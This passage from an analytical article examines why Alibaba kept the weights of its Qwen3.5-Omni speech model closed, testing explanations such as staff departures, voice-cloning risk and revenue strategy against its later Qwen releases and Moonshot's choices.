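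The timing fits the idea that these changes led to the closed release. Alibaba published the weights of the large Qwen3.5 model while Lin was there and withheld those of Qwen3.5-Omni less than four weeks after he resigned. With Lin gone, there may have been nobody senior enough to argue for an open release.

However, Alibaba had already kept the December update of Qwen3-Omni-Flash closed while Lin was technical lead. His departure may also have resulted from the change in strategy rather than caused it. The Financial Times reports that disagreements over strategy led to the departures, and that senior managers had been pressing Lin about the resources spent on open models. The pressure grew after the Chinese companies MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot released models around the lunar new year that beat Qwen at coding. The departures are therefore consistent with the revenue explanation and help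 explain why the policy changed between February and March.

A simpler possibility is that the team had too few people to prepare the weights for release. Lin said in January that the team was "stretched thin". But it published another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in mid-April and has had eight months since then to publish Qwen3.5-Omni.

Some people speculated around the time of Lin's resignation that the Chinese government had told companies to stop giving away their models. Kevin Xu rejects this, pointing out that Premier Li Qiang promised support for open-source AI in his annual work report the day after Lin resigned. Alibaba also published a much larger model in August, which is hard to reconcile with a general ban. The government could have objected privately to particular models, but there is no evidence that it did.

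### The risk of voice cloning

By publishing the weights, Alibaba would have lost control over how people use the model's voice cloning. That would be a respectable reason to withhold them, but Alibaba hasn't given it.

Alibaba had also published a voice-cloning model, Qwen3-TTS, before Qwen3.5-Omni, and was still offering it after the Qwen3.6 models came out. Qwen lists it among its collections of downloadable models, and the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* describes cloning a voice from three seconds of speech. If Alibaba had withheld Qwen3.5-Omni mainly to prevent voice cloning, it would have had good reason to withdraw Qwen3-TTS too.

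Qwen3.5-Omni could still be more dangerous than a model that only reads text aloud, because it can listen and reply. A criminal could use it to impersonate a relative in a live phone call. But the criminal could get a similar result, with somewhat more delay and effort, by connecting Qwen3-TTS to speech recognition and language models. Alibaba could also have published only the Thinker, which can't speak.

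### What Alibaba released next

Alibaba's later releases help test these explanations, most of which lead to different expectations. If size were the obstacle, Alibaba should have kept its largest models closed. If the departures had ended its support for open models, it should have published few or none. If voice cloning were the problem, it should have been willing to publish a model that takes in sound but can't speak.

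| Model | Released in 2026 | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2 April | Not published |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Mid-April | Published |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | April | Not published |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Between April and August | Published |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Between April and August | Not published |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August | Text-only version published |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August | Published |
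| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 18 September | No sign of publication |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | By October | Published |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November | Not published |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December | Published |

Until August, Alibaba kept its most capable models closed and published the weights of smaller ones. *Qwen3.6*, a post on the website of the Italian technology company noze, notes that the weights of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B came out about fifteen days after the closed Plus model and treats this as a deliberate combination of paid and downloadable versions. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* interprets the pattern as an attempt to earn revenue from the best models rather than reach as many users as possible. Both interpretations fit what Alibaba said on 2 April.

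Alibaba then published the weights of a Max model for the first time. 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) dates the announcement to the night of 12 August. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* presents the release as an answer to Moonshot, which had published the weights of its own very large model, Kimi K3, about two weeks earlier. The release shows that size was not a general obstacle to publishing weights and that Alibaba could continue large open releases without Lin.

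It is also a problem for the simplest version of the revenue explanation, in which Alibaba always keeps its best models to itself. But the terms protected much of Alibaba's business. According to 华尔街见闻, the published version accepts only text and always uses its thinking mode, while the paid version also accepts images and lets customers turn thinking off. The licence lets a clinic run the model free of charge, but companies that sell access to models or AI work assistants need Alibaba's permission if their group's revenue exceeds $50 million over twelve months.

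Alibaba could have used the same kind of licence for Qwen3.5-Omni, so revenue alone doesn't explain why it didn't. Competition is another possible reason, because withholding a text model brings in less when customers can download a similar one from Moonshot. But Qwen3.5-Omni also had an open competitor, LongCat-Flash-Omni, a 560-billion-parameter model that takes in sound and can speak. The Chinese company Meituan had published its weights in autumn 2025. Competition also didn't lead Alibaba to publish Qwen4-Max in November, although Moonshot had just published a newer flagship.

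Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash is the clearest evidence against the voice-cloning explanation. Its standard version returns only text, so it can't clone anyone's voice, but there is no sign that Alibaba has published its weights. Alibaba released two accompanying tools for long-running and real-time work, Qwen-MM-Plugins and Qwen-Live Harness, according to TechNode, but they don't let anyone run the model privately.

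None of the open models in the table takes in sound, though neither does the paid Qwen4-Max. Alibaba may treat sound as a feature worth charging for, as well as holding back its most capable models. The newsletter AI Central reports that Alibaba also hadn't released the weights of its video generator Wan 2.5 or of newer image models, and links this to the cloud revenue target. But an insider told the Financial Times in April that Alibaba had developed Happy Horse, an open video generator released anonymously.

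*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the November release with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3.8-Max is the only earlier Max model with published weights. Alibaba promised in its announcement to open smaller Qwen4 models but didn't mention Max's weights, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (박, 2026). It kept that promise within three weeks. Alibaba may still publish Max's weights, since it also published those of Qwen3.8-Max after launch.

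Alibaba did discuss misuse when it launched Qwen4-Max. Stan reports that the company removed training data meant to improve the model's skill at cyberattacks and added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Alibaba presented these as safety measures, not as reasons for keeping the weights closed, and they are little evidence of why it withheld the weights of a speech model released in March.

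The revenue explanation fits the later releases best, and the reorganisation helps explain their timing. But the revenue explanation fits partly because it is so flexible. A company seeking revenue might withhold a model to sell access to it or publish one to attract customers, so almost any release can be made to fit. It also doesn't easily explain why Qwen3.5-Omni is still closed. The cheaper Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash has replaced it for most purposes, so publishing the old weights would now lose Alibaba fewer sales. The company may want to keep the customers who still use it for cloned voices, or avoid letting competitors study a speech system that the successor still uses.

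Moonshot's choice shows that a need for revenue doesn't force a company to keep its best model closed. It published the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Tsai had argued in February that companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open ones, while companies like Alibaba can make money from them through their cloud services. By that argument, Moonshot had more reason than Alibaba to withhold its flagship's weights, but twelve days later Alibaba launched a flagship without publishing its weights. Moonshot may have had more to gain from publicity and fewer existing customers to lose. It had also protected itself with the licence for Kimi K3, which, like Alibaba's, requires some companies to get permission before selling access to the model.
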